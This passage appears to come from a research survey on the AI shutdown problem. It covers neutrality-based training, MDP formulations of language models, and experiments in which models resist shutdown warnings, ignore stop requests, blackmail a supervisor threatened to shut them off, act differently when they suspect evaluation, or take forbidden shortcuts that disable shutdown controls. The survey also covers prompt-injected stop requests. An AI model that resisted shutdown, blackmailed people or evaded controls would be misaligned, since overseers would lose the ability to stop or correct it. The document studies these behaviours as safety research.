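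In the April test of this kind, the models could influence a human overseer to delay shutdown, but doing so cost them coins whether shutdown came early or late. Models with ordinary training did so in 91% of cases and DReST models in 47%. In June, Cullen and colleagues reported results for two larger models on more varied tasks, such as drafting speeches. After training, the average probability of paying to delay shutdown fell from 62% to 30% for Qwen3-8B and from 42% to 23% for Llama-3.1-8B. The share of prompts for which delaying shutdown was the most likely answer fell from more than half to at most about 1%.

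The October revision described earlier replaced these figures with much weaker results. So far, random choice between lengths has carried over to new tasks better than unwillingness to pay has.

### What neutrality costs

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad objects that neutral agents perform worse whenever running for longer would let them achieve more. Suppose an agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short run, or press a button and collect one worth 4 in a long run. An agent that maximises coin value always gets 4, while a perfectly neutral agent gets 3 on average. If the second coin is worth 100, the maximising agent gets 100 and the neutral agent averages 51. The neutral agent's usefulness is 1 in both cases, because usefulness is measured only against the best possible run of the same length.

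Thorstad compares a neutral agent's reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes. The argument is that you will be better off having kept the money whether or not you go to jail, so you should keep it. This leaves out that not paying makes jail more likely. Similarly, a neutral agent does its best for each length of run but ignores its own influence on the length.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. Thornley's theory contains a partial answer to the objection. An agent tosses a coin only when it can settle the length of its run for certain, as in the training tasks. In the wider world, almost any option leaves some chance of both early and late shutdown. Thornley proves that under further conditions a POST agent then stops choosing at random and picks the option $X$ with the largest value of

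$$\sum_l u(X \mid l)$$

where $u(X \mid l)$ is the value of the option if shutdown comes after $l$ steps. The probabilities of the different lengths do not appear in the sum. The agent acts like someone who is certain that nothing they do affects how long they will live, but who otherwise makes sensible plans. Thornley argues that such an agent can still be useful. If its task does not depend on extending its own run, it loses nothing by being unwilling to do so, and people remain free to give it more time.

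This answer reduces the drawback but does not remove it. Suppose one plan is worth 10 if shutdown comes early and 4 if it comes late, and another is worth 5 and 8. The sums are 14 and 13, so the agent picks the first plan even when shutdown has a 0.9 probability of coming late and the plans are worth 4.6 and 7.7 on average. Designers can give late shutdown more weight, but the weights stay fixed when circumstances change. The agent would also make no effort to avoid an accident whose only effect was to end its run early. The same property keeps it from trying to avoid a human's shutdown request, so a designer cannot remove the first behavior and keep the second without teaching the agent to tell accidents from shutdown requests.

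Whether the loss of performance is justified depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without such training. Thorstad considers the case for expecting catastrophic resistance too weak to justify a large loss. Thornley intends POST as a third line of defence, in case developers fail both to give agents the right goals and to make them reliably averse to resisting shutdown. He expects it to be easier to train than either, because the length of a run can be measured, whereas telling whether an agent resisted shutdown requires a judgement about what people wanted. Cullen and colleagues leave open whether making agents robustly neutral is as hard as giving them the right goals, which would make neutrality a poor backstop.

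## Writing a language model as a policy

The agents in the previous section mostly moved around small grids, where the states and actions were obvious. A language model's inputs and outputs are text, so a modeller has to decide what text counts as a state or an action, and when an episode ends. Different decisions give different MDPs for the same model, and some conclusions about shutdown depend on which MDP the modeller chooses.

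A language model's input at each step is its context, which is all the text available to it, including instructions, earlier messages and tool results. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program then draws one token, adds it to the context and runs the model again. The software around the model, called the harness, builds the context, runs tool calls and determines when to stop.

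### Tokens, turns and whole answers

An action can be a single token, a turn or a whole answer. A turn is everything the model writes before a tool or a user replies, so it often ends in a tool call.

| | One token | One turn | One whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt and all tokens so far | All messages, replies and tool results so far | The prompt |
| Transition | Add the token to the context | Add the turn and whatever comes back | Go to a final state |
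| Reward | Usually 0 until the last token | After some turns, or only after the last | One score |
| End of episode | An end-of-sequence token or a length limit | The task ends or turns run out | Immediately |

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes treating each token as an action as the default in current training. *Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) argues for treating each turn as an action when the model uses tools. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) lists versions in which an action is a whole answer or a step of reasoning.

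Within a turn, token-level transitions are deterministic. If the model writes "cat", the next state is the old context with "cat" added at the end, so all the randomness is in the policy. When a tool or a user replies, the transition can also be random, because the model does not choose the reply. For example, the same search may return different results tomorrow. *SeeUPO* (2026) therefore treats token-level transitions as non-deterministic in multi-turn tasks.

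As long as nothing is dropped from the context, it is a complete history, so the Markov property holds trivially. This is true even when tool replies depend on hidden facts. For example, a colleague may have edited a file that the model is about to open. The context does not show whether this happened, but in a given deployment, each possible version of the file has some probability given the text so far. The transition function accounts for this uncertainty, so the state does not need to include the hidden fact. In an office where colleagues edit files more often, the same context would have different transition probabilities.

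The number of states is enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a prompt has $50{,}000^{10}$, or about $10^{47}$, possible ten-token continuations. With the Llama 3 models' vocabulary of 128,000, it has about $10^{51}$. No context recurs within an episode, and two episodes rarely share more than the prompt and the first few tokens after it. A learner therefore cannot estimate a state's value by visiting it repeatedly, and has to generalise from similar texts.

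An agent can also have many possible actions at each turn. *Sparsity Is Necessary* (Majumdar, 2026) models an agent that can call a set of tools at once. If the agent has 10,000 tools and can call up to three per turn, there are about 167 billion possible sets, not counting the different inputs the model could write for each tool.

The three versions are consistent with one another, since the probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

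$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

A small change per token can add up to a large change per turn. If an update makes the model pick a different token once in a thousand, a 200-token turn will contain at least one different token 18% of the time. Gunter and colleagues' guarantee for fixed policies limits how much the action probabilities change, so its strength depends on whether an action is a token or a turn.

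When nothing interrupts an answer and only the finished text earns a reward, a token-level MDP may add little. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues that it reduces to a contextual bandit, a problem with one choice per situation and no later states to plan for. Tasks with tools have later states, because a search result can change what the model should do next. For such tasks, *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) nests a token-level MDP inside each turn of a turn-level MDP.

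### What the size of a step changes

A token-level MDP has absorbing states that are unrelated to shutdown. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) counts any context that contains an end-of-sequence token as absorbing. With a length limit, every model then finishes its answer with probability 1, even one that answers with a refusal to stop. Treating these states as a safe set would therefore classify every language model as safe. To study shutdown, a modeller has to define it for the whole run or for the process that runs the model.

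The discount factor also depends on the size of a step. Suppose a run has ten turns of 200 tokens each and one reward at the end. With a discount factor of 0.99 per turn, the reward counts for 91% of its full value at the first turn. With 0.99 per token, it counts for about two billionths at the first token. Yang and colleagues report that nearly all training frameworks use a discount factor of 1, and point out that a lower factor would favour shorter answers.

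A theorem about patient agents therefore needs a stated unit of time. In the earlier example with three jobs and one Off state, an agent with discount factor $\gamma$ avoided shutdown with probability $1/2 + \gamma/4$. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 per turn, this probability is 75%. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 per token and each turn takes 200 tokens, the discount factor per turn is 0.13 and the probability is 53%.

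Li and colleagues tested whether the size of a step affects training. They used PPO, which trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the value of each state. In a token-level MDP, the context usually grows by one token at a time but sometimes by a whole tool reply, and they argue that this makes the critic less accurate. They propose estimating values once per turn instead. They also tried GRPO, which has no critic and gives every token in a run the same credit, based on how the run's reward compares with those of other attempts at the same task. The table shows average rewards on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

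| Task | Model | GRPO | PPO, tokens | PPO, turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B, no reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning | Crashed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban | Qwen2.5-3B | Crashed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban | Qwen2.5-7B | Crashed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

The turn version did better in every row, though only slightly on WebShop. Some of the advantage may come from tuning, since the turn version worked best with a discount factor of 0.99, while the token version was limited to 1 because training diverged at lower values.

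The modeller also chooses where to place the reward. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (2025) trains the same kind of agent in MDPs that differ only in where the reward is placed. One gives a single reward on the last token of the run, and another adds rewards on the last token of each turn.

### MDP or POMDP

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes training on human preferences as a single-step MDP and the training of agents as a multi-step POMDP, in which the language model observes only part of the world.

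Papers on agents do not consistently follow this division. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) uses an MDP whose states are interaction histories. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) uses a POMDP whose policy acts on the interaction history. Both policies map histories to action probabilities, so the two labels describe the same kind of agent.

Some papers use the term POMDP loosely. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) calls its problem a POMDP but writes the policy as a function of the state, which the agent in a POMDP cannot see. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) also uses the term, but in its formulation the next observation depends only on the current observation and action, as in an MDP.

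*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2026) uses an MDP whose state is what the agent can access, such as the contents of a web page. As an example of a missing reward, it describes a form that appears to have gone through, although the agent never learns whether it filled in each field correctly. This missing information can also break the Markov property, because two identical confirmation pages can follow different orders, which lead to different pages later.

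For shutdown, the main difference is that a POMDP's hidden state includes whether the agent is off, so the text can be wrong about it. In an MDP whose states are histories, the modeller has to define Off by something in the text, such as a message confirming that the process has ended. Gunter and colleagues avoided this by adding hidden facts to their embedding-based states.

Hidden facts matter because commands can fail. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an instruction to turn off the lights that works 90% of the time. *MAGMA-GEN* (Bernat, Grard and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training language models to direct robots, distinguishes a bad decision from a good decision that failed in execution, and notes that the two can look the same afterwards. If a process is still running after a shutdown request, the model may have refused,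 or it may have issued the correct command to a broken tool.

Lin and colleagues also give the agent a "belief state", by which they mean its internal understanding of the world. An ordinary POMDP is equivalent to an MDP over beliefs because its belief state gives the exact probability of each hidden state. The agent's understanding need not be exact, since a language model may have all the evidence in its context and still draw the wrong conclusion.

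### Compact states

Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, accept that a history can contain everything relevant but argue that it is a poor state to learn from. Their simplest example is a lock with ten positions and two possible actions at each. The right action moves the agent forward and the wrong one sends it back to the start. A small network given its current position learned the sequence within 30,000 training steps, while a network given only its past actions had not learned it after 800,000. The second network had enough information to work out its position, but it had to learn that many different histories lead to the same position.

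They then trained language models on three puzzles in which the state is the current board. One version of each model saw the starting board and all its own moves, another saw only the current board, and a third saw every board and move so far. The table gives the percentage of attempts that solved the puzzle.

| Model and puzzle | Starting board and moves | All boards and moves | Current board only |
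|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Sudoku | 93.5 | 91.1 | 97.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 2.3 | 57.4 | 76.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, Futoshiki | 0.1 | 44.4 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Sudoku | 0.0 | 83.0 | 86.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Sokoban | 1.0 | 43.6 | 89.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Futoshiki | 61.3 | 67.4 | 79.8 |

Showing models the current board usually helped a great deal, and removing the history helped further. However, Yuan and Xie did not let the models reason before each move, because models that could reason tended to work out future boards for themselves. The results therefore show how hard it is to learn from a history without writing out intermediate steps, and provide little evidence about models that write long chains of reasoning.

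In these experiments, the puzzle program supplied the compact state during training, and a separate model predicted it during testing. If that model makes a mistake with probability at most $\varepsilon$ per step, and rewards are between 0 and 1, Yuan and Xie's theorem limits the additional loss of return over $H$ steps to $2H^3\varepsilon$. For an error rate of one in 10,000, this limit is 0.2 over ten steps, out of a possible return of 10. Over a hundred steps it is 200, which guarantees nothing because the largest possible return is 100.

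The state is easy to choose for a board puzzle because the rules determine what matters. For a code repository, Yuan and Xie suggest using the current code and the latest test results. An agent given only this state would have no record of a user's earlier request to stop after the next test, so the designer would also need to include outstanding requests.

### Do language environments have states?

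Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues (2026), in *State-Centric Decision Process*, make a stronger claim. They argue that environments such as web browsers, code terminals and text-based simulators fail to supply four things that any analysis with an MDP needs:

- a state space;
- a map from observations to states;
- certified transitions, meaning that something has checked that the action really led to the new state;
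- a termination criterion, which determines when the task is complete.

Jeong and colleagues start from the fact that which states are useful depends on the goal. Two visits to an online shop that differ only in the delivery address are equivalent for an agent summarising product reviews, but not for one placing an order. A state space detailed enough for every goal would have to keep nearly the whole history, and anything coarser suits only some goals. They conclude that no fixed state space exists, so the transition function is undefined, as are the value functions and Bellman equations that depend on it. They reject POMDPs as a solution because a POMDP already assumes a set of hidden states and a transition function.

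In this method, the agent constructs states as it works. The states are predicates, which are statements that an observation can confirm or contradict. For a question about a runner, one predicate might be that the agent has worked out the runner's average pace, and the next that it has used this pace to find the total distance. The agent performs four operations.

1. *Propose* writes a chain of predicates that leads from the starting point to the goal.
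2. *Realize* chooses an action intended to make the next predicate true.
3. *Validate* compares the result with the plan and counts how many of the next predicates now hold. These become certified states. One piece of code might satisfy both predicates about the runner at once.
4. *Replan* rewrites the rest of the plan after too many failed attempts at the same predicate.

The run ends when Validate certifies the goal. Jeong and colleagues prove that the next certified state depends only on the present certified state and the remaining plan, assuming that the environment's response depends on the past only through these two things. The proof relies heavily on this assumption, which is false if an earlier action used up the last of a chemical and no predicate recorded it.

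The proof also requires Realize to ignore the earlier history, but in the implementation its prompts include a growing record of failed attempts so that the model does not repeat them. Two runs with the same certified state and plan can therefore produce different actions if their earlier failures differed. Adding the record to the state would restore the Markov property, but it would also put part of the raw history back into the state.

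Jeong and colleagues tested the method on five benchmarks, against methods that likewise involve no additional training.

| Benchmark | Task | Measure | Their method | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | Plan a trip under constraints | Final pass rate | 65.6% | 44.4% |
| AssistantBench | Research questions on the web | Accuracy | 31.8% | 28.3% |
| ScienceWorld | Do experiments in a text simulator | Average score | 59.2 | 47.9 |
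| HotpotQA | Combine facts from Wikipedia | Exact match | 58.3% | 54.2% |
| MuSiQue | Combine longer chains of facts | Exact match | 41.4% | 34.2% |

On ScienceWorld, the new method's lead over the best alternative grew from 2 points on short tasks to 16 on long ones, which supports the claim that explicit states help more over longer runs. On the hardest AssistantBench questions, it scored slightly below a system that could browse pages interactively. The comparisons are uneven because many alternatives used other language models. On MuSiQue, for example, the new method used GPT-4o and the best alternative used the older GPT-3.

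Checking seems to account for much of the improvement. When Validate accepted every result, the ScienceWorld score fell from 59.2 to 15.7, and a measure of partial correctness on MuSiQue fell from 51.9 to 10.1. These figures are partly estimates, because Jeong and colleagues rescaled them using factors calculated from the recorded runs. On TravelPlanner, ordinary code removed every option that broke a constraint before the model chose, so any choice would pass. The researchers also wrote the list of predicate types themselves. The large improvement there is therefore weak evidence that an agent can construct its own states.

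None of the experiments tests whether language environments lack the four inputs. A version with the same checks but no Markov property might do as well. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that they have not applied any further MDP method to the certified runs. The results do show that it helps to have a model commit to a checkable statement before acting.

Certification can also be wrong. When Validate certified the goal, the final answer was correct about 79% of the time on HotpotQA and 60% on MuSiQue. If a similar check certified the statement "the agent has shut down", a modeller could not assume that every certified state was safe.

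Raw histories supply most of what Jeong and colleagues consider missing. The set of all histories is a state space that does not change with the goal, and each new observation extends the history. For a given deployment, every action has some probability of leading to each longer history, and the log records which one occurred. Value functions are also well defined, and Li and colleagues' critic estimates them. Jeong and colleagues' own argument supports using histories as states, since they concede that a state space keeping the whole history would work for every goal.

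Neither histories nor physical environments come with a test of whether the task is complete. In a warehouse, a modeller has to decide which arrangements of boxes count as states and when the job is done. Gridworlds seem different only because their programmers have already made these choices. Jeong and colleagues are right that raw histories are hard to use, as Yuan and Xie's experiments confirm. But the difficulty is finding a useful description, and the claim that an MDP cannot be defined at all is too strong.

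### Goals that arrive in the prompt

A language model usually gets its goal as part of its input. The policy in *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* takes a written goal along with each observation, and the reward in *AgentGym-RL* depends on the instruction as well as the state. The same weights can therefore be near-optimal for one instruction and useless for another. Zhang and colleagues trained a language model on example runs, then put further examples in the prompt so that it could act in MDPs that were not in its training data.

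Judging whether "the policy" is near-optimal thus requires a reward function for each prompt. This affects the theorems that count reward functions, because a model that keeps receiving new goals does not have one fixed goal drawn at random from a set. Its behaviour across goals depends on how it learned to interpret instructions during training.

The goal can also change during a run. In Bernat and colleagues' model, the hidden state includes the current goal and rules, and each new instruction may revise them. A shutdown request can then be a new goal, rather than an obstacle to an existing one as it was in the three-state machine. An agent that places no value on staying on might still ignore the request because it misunderstood which instruction takes priority.

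### Contexts that lose information

Long runs may exceed the amount of text a model can process, and shortening that text changes the state. Yang and colleagues describe harnesses that cut the oldest text, systems that periodically replace past turns with a summary, and a method that erases intermediate reasoning once the model has used it.

Bernat and colleagues write the shortened history as $m = f(h)$, where $f$ may cut, summarise or retrieve text. The probability of an action after history $h$ and a new observation $o$ is then

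$$\pi(a \mid h, o) = \pi_\theta(a \mid f(h), o)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. Changing $f$ changes the policy over histories even if nobody touches the weights.

Suppose a user asks an agent to stop after finishing the current file, but the harness keeps only the last ten messages. If the file takes twelve more messages, the request is no longer in the context when the agent should stop. The context is then the same as if the user had never asked, so the model must give each action the same probability in both cases. Even a model that follows every request in its context would therefore keep working.

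Summaries lose information less predictably. If each new summary keeps the instruction with probability 0.95, the instruction survives ten rounds with probability of about 0.60. When the model writes its own summaries, its outputs determine part of its next state, so an incomplete summary can remove a request the model would otherwise have followed.

Majumdar proves that, under certain assumptions, an imperfect summary of the past reduces an agent's expected performance by at most an amount proportional to the summary's error. Like the earlier bound on lost return, this bound does not guarantee that shutdown behaviour is preserved, because a summary that omits one short shutdown request may barely reduce performance on the task.

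A language model's policy includes the settings used to sample tokens as well as the weights. For example, a low temperature makes likely tokens more likely, and a high temperature evens out the probabilities. Suppose the next token decides between complying and refusing, with probabilities of 90% and 10% at a temperature of 1. The chance of complying rises to 98.8% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 75% at a temperature of 2. Some harnesses also block tokens that would form an invalid tool call.

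### One set of weights, many characters

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role Play with Large Language Models*, suggest thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. The prompt and conversation indicate what kind of character it is, and the model continues the text accordingly. In their example, a game of twenty questions, the model writes that it has thought of an object and then answers questions about it. If the user repeatedly regenerates the final reply, the model may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier answers. The model never settled on one object, and they argue that it may not have settled on one character either.

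This account makes it risky to infer a lasting goal from one conversation, because a different prompt may produce a character without that goal. Shanahan and colleagues warn that a model playing a character who wants to survive could still do real damage if it has access to tools.

The policy description is compatible with role play, since a policy can give any action probabilities it likes to each context. But it does not show which contexts go together. Suppose a prompt is consistent with two characters. The model plays a cooperative one, who complies with 99% of shutdown requests, with probability 0.9, and a stubborn one, who complies with 10%, with probability 0.1. The chance that it complies with the first request is

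$$0.9 \times 0.99 + 0.1 \times 0.10 = 0.90$$

If it ignores that request, the stubborn character becomes much more likely, because it is the one that usually ignores requests. Its probability rises to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.90}{0.1 \times 0.90 + 0.9 \times 0.01} = 0.91$$

and the chance that the model complies with a second request falls to 18%. The weights and the policy are the same throughout, and only the context has changed. Developers train models to play one consistent assistant, which should make such shifts smaller, but how much smaller is an empirical question. A test that made one request per conversation would report 90% compliance for this model and would miss how it behaves after a refusal.

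## Shutdown tests on language models

Researchers have tested dozens of language models by telling them to stop in the middle of a task. In the three-state machine, this request is a state with two possible actions, comply and ignore. A real model receives the request as text, alongside other text that tells it to finish a job, and can respond with any text. Its behavior depends heavily on details that the three-state machine leaves out.

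### A warning before the next problem

In an experiment that Thorstad describes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems, which each model fetched one at a time with a command. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would run a script to shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

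Adding an instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the prompt said that the instruction applied even if shutdown interfered with the task. It fell to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction". The position of the instruction also affected resistance (Zhang, Li and colleagues, *SurvAIval*, 2026). Telling models that they would never run again modestly increased resistance in those that already resisted.

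A fixed policy can behave this way, because each wording puts the model in a different starting state. But no single pair of rewards for Work and Off could explain these results, so the rewards would also have to depend on the instructions.

In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda investigated early reports of this behaviour. They built a similar environment and used a stricter measure, under which a model complied only if it requested the next problem immediately, without looking around first. They ran each version 1,000 times on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

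| What the model was told | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown before the warning | 7% |
| In advance, to comply with any shutdown message | 84% |
| That shutdown takes priority over the problems, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| To shut down only after submitting its answers | 100% |

With the clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run, with 500 runs each. The instructions told the model to keep requesting problems, because Gemini had sometimes tried to accept shutdown by issuing no more commands, which looked like resistance. In other runs, the model's written reasoning included statements that it had to finish the task or save its answers, and often raised the possibility that the warning was part of the puzzle.

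Google DeepMind's team concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour and that the environment provided little evidence of a drive to survive. They did not rule out a mild preference for staying on, or claim that their wording would always work. Schlatter and colleagues' clarified prompts were less effective in this environment than the team's own.

The three-state machine helps show what the last row of the table can settle. Suppose the machine has finished its work, staying on is worth $s$ per step for its own sake, and following a request is worth $b$ once. With a discount factor of 0.9, ignoring the request is worth $s/(1-0.9) = 10s$, so the machine complies whenever

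$$b > 10s$$

Full compliance after the task is therefore compatible with some value for staying on, as long as obedience is worth more.

A commenter on the post similarly objected that a model may well recognise that avoiding shutdown would help with its task, but give more weight to an explicit instruction. The commenter added that developers could not write such an instruction for every harmful action that happens to be useful. One of the investigators replied that the experiment showed only a narrow form of this reasoning, in which shutdown would interrupt a particular task, and did not show that training had produced a general tendency towards self-preservation. The commenter answered that the narrow form was the original concern, because the same reasoning applies to almost any task.

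The commenter is right that agents in the MDP theorems avoid Off because of the rewards available elsewhere, and need no separate drive to survive. But the investigators' distinction matters for fixing the problem, because if resistance comes from two conflicting instructions, stating which has priority may be enough.

### Stop requests in recorded work

*ShutdownMod*, the test of coding agents mentioned earlier, covers many more situations than the maths experiment. Biyani and colleagues, including Thornley, cut off recorded sessions at random points and added a request to stop. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check the request's cryptographic signature. They tested seven models with six differently worded requests at ten points in each of 150 tasks or sessions, making 63,000 trials in total.

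| Dataset | Content | Stopped | Non-compliant | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Software bugs to fix | 96.8% | 0.8% | 2.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Command-line tasks | 90.3% | 3.6% | 6.0% |
| SWE-chat | Real developers' sessions with a coding agent | 96.7% | 1.4% | 1.9% |

The highest non-compliance rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on all three datasets.

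A reply was non-compliant if it postponed, refused or issued more commands for the task. Replies that did none of these but also failed to stop, such as empty or garbled ones, counted as "no decision". The three-state machine has no such outcome, since anything other than complying leads back to Work. Counting every failure to stop as non-compliance would raise Qwen's non-compliance rate on Terminal-Bench from 11.7% to 26.1%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 8.5% to 28.5%. Which figure matters in practice depends on whether the harness would continue or stop after a garbled reply.

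On the two benchmarks, the researchers inspected the commands that models proposed without executing them, and in SWE-chat a filter blocked the commands, so the trials did not shut anything down. The experiment therefore measures how likely a model is to choose to stop in a given context, and does not show whether an agent would reach Off. A model that refused once might have stopped at the second request. Biyani and colleagues also point out that an agent that persuaded its operator never to ask it to stop would pass their test.

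The wording of the request had large effects. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen failed to comply with 27.5% of requests that mentioned a production emergency but only 2.3% of those that described the task as cancelled. On SWE-chat, Qwen's non-compliance was highest for a plain instruction to stop, at 18.2%. Across all models, cancellation produced the least non-compliance on every dataset. This fits the view that models continue in order to finish their tasks, because a cancelled task is no longer worth finishing. In the three-state machine, cancellation would be like reducing the reward for work to zero. The evidence is only suggestive, since the requests also differed in other ways.

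Another language model classified the reasons given in non-compliant replies.

| Stated reason | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request seems suspicious | 7.8% | 38.6% | 20.7% |
| The task comes first | 12.0% | 22.0% | 25.8% |
| The work is nearly finished | 14.4% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
| Agrees to stop, but chooses "postpone" | 1.8% | 0.0% | 18.5% |
| None | 52.1% | 23.9% | 9.1% |
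| Other | 12.0% | 10.1% | 17.8% |

These labels describe what the models wrote, which may differ from what caused the replies. The fourth row, which accounts for 46% of the classified non-compliant replies to the plain stop instruction in SWE-chat, looks like confusion about the commands. In other replies, the model misread the request itself. After being told that 95% of the token budget was gone and that it must stop immediately, Kimi K3 wrote that it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out.

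### Whose request is it?

A coding agent has good reason to be suspicious, because the files and web pages it reads may contain prompt injections, which are pieces of text that strangers planted to hijack an agent. The agent therefore faces a POMDP in which the hidden state includes who sent the request, and checking the signature is an action that reveals the sender.

Biyani and colleagues also ran the two benchmarks without a signature or a trusted operator. On Terminal-Bench, the reported non-compliance rate rose from 0% to 23.0% for Fable 5 and from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen. However, replies with no decision counted as non-compliant only in the runs without the check. To remove this difference, the first two columns below give the share of all replies that did not stop.

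In another test, also without a check, the researchers planted a request in files and query results that the agents read during their tasks. Here the correct response was to carry on. The last two columns compare how often each model stopped when the request arrived directly and when it was planted.

| Model, on Terminal-Bench 2 | Did not stop, with check | Did not stop, without check | Stopped for direct request | Stopped for planted request |
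|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 26.1% | 47.5% | 82% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.5% | 6.7% | 100% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 5.9% | 29.1% | 100% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 6.1% | 23.0% | 96% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6% | 7.3% | 100% | 15 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.2% | 4.0% | 100% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 100% | 12 of 32 |

Removing the check still made six of the seven models less likely to stop, but it made DeepSeek much more likely to stop. The check may not explain the whole change in the other six, because the runs without it also left out the instructions about a trusted operator and a line describing the request as signed. GPT-5.6-Sol verified only 7% of the signatures on Terminal-Bench but stopped almost every time. A valid signature also didn't guarantee compliance, since 61% of the non-compliant replies in SWE-chat came after the model had confirmed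 that the request was genuine.

The last two columns only partly support Biyani and colleagues' conclusion that agents with no way to check a request trade one failure for the other. Fable 5 stopped for 96% of direct requests but only one of the 32 planted ones, so it could largely tell them apart by where the text appeared. Kimi and DeepSeek also distinguished them fairly well, while Gemini usually stopped for both.

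A score based only on reaching Off would reward Gemini for this. In an MDP where shutdown is just an absorbing state, an agent that stops for its operator and one that stops for a stranger end in the same state. To distinguish them, the modeller has to include the source of the request in the state.

### Histories that another model wrote

Inserting a request into a recorded session relies on the Markov property. If the context is the state, it does not matter who wrote it. This is exactly true of a language model with fixed weights and settings, which gives the same next-token probabilities whether the model itself, another model or a researcher wrote the earlier text.

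On the two benchmarks, each model continued a history that it had produced itself. In SWE-chat, all seven continued the same developers' sessions, in which another model may have written the agent's part. The trials are still a valid measure of how each model responds to those contexts. They do not show how often it would reach such contexts by itself. The overall probability of stopping is

$$\Pr(\text{stop}) = \sum_h d(h)\,\pi(\text{stop} \mid h)$$

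where $d(h)$ is the probability that the request arrives after history $h$. Replaying a session tests $\pi$, but takes $d$ from the recordings. A model that works differently from the one in the recordings could have a different overall rate in deployment, even if every replayed answer was accurate.

A constructed history can also influence what a model does next. *Why Did My Model Do That?* investigated a case in which DeepSeek R1 deceived its user, and found that the model did so to stay consistent with earlier behaviour that the investigators had written for it. If the agent in a recorded session worked single-mindedly, a model that continues the session may do the same.

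The context may also reveal that the situation is a test. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It then blackmailed the supervisor over the affair. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the samples in which it said the situation was real, but only 6.5% of those in which it said it was being evaluated.

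Replaying real work may help with this problem. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to rate how likely each transcript was to be an evaluation. After the shutdown request, the ratings averaged 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench, but 0.79 for SWE-chat. Real deployment transcripts from another collection averaged 0.81. These ratings do not show whether the tested models suspected they were being evaluated.

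### Finishing the task or staying on

In most shutdown tests, an agent trying to finish its task and an agent trying to survive would do the same thing. Telling them apart requires changing one incentive without changing the other.

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) tested whether agents in a simulated world would risk their survival for a task. The agents were instructed to fetch treasure from beyond a lethal poison zone. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the instruction every time, so the task outweighed survival in this setting.

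*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven realistic computer tasks, each with an approved method and a shortcut that was usually forbidden. In some tasks, the shortcut interfered with controls that would shut down a machine or a training run. Models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 trials (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of these. Blocking the approved method raised the rate from 4 in 210 to 37 in 210. Describing the stakes as existential had almost no effect. When the shortcut was permitted, making it useless for the task lowered the rate by 7.6 percentage points. The models' behaviour thus depended mainly on whether the shortcut helped with the task, although these figures also include shortcuts unrelated to shutdown.

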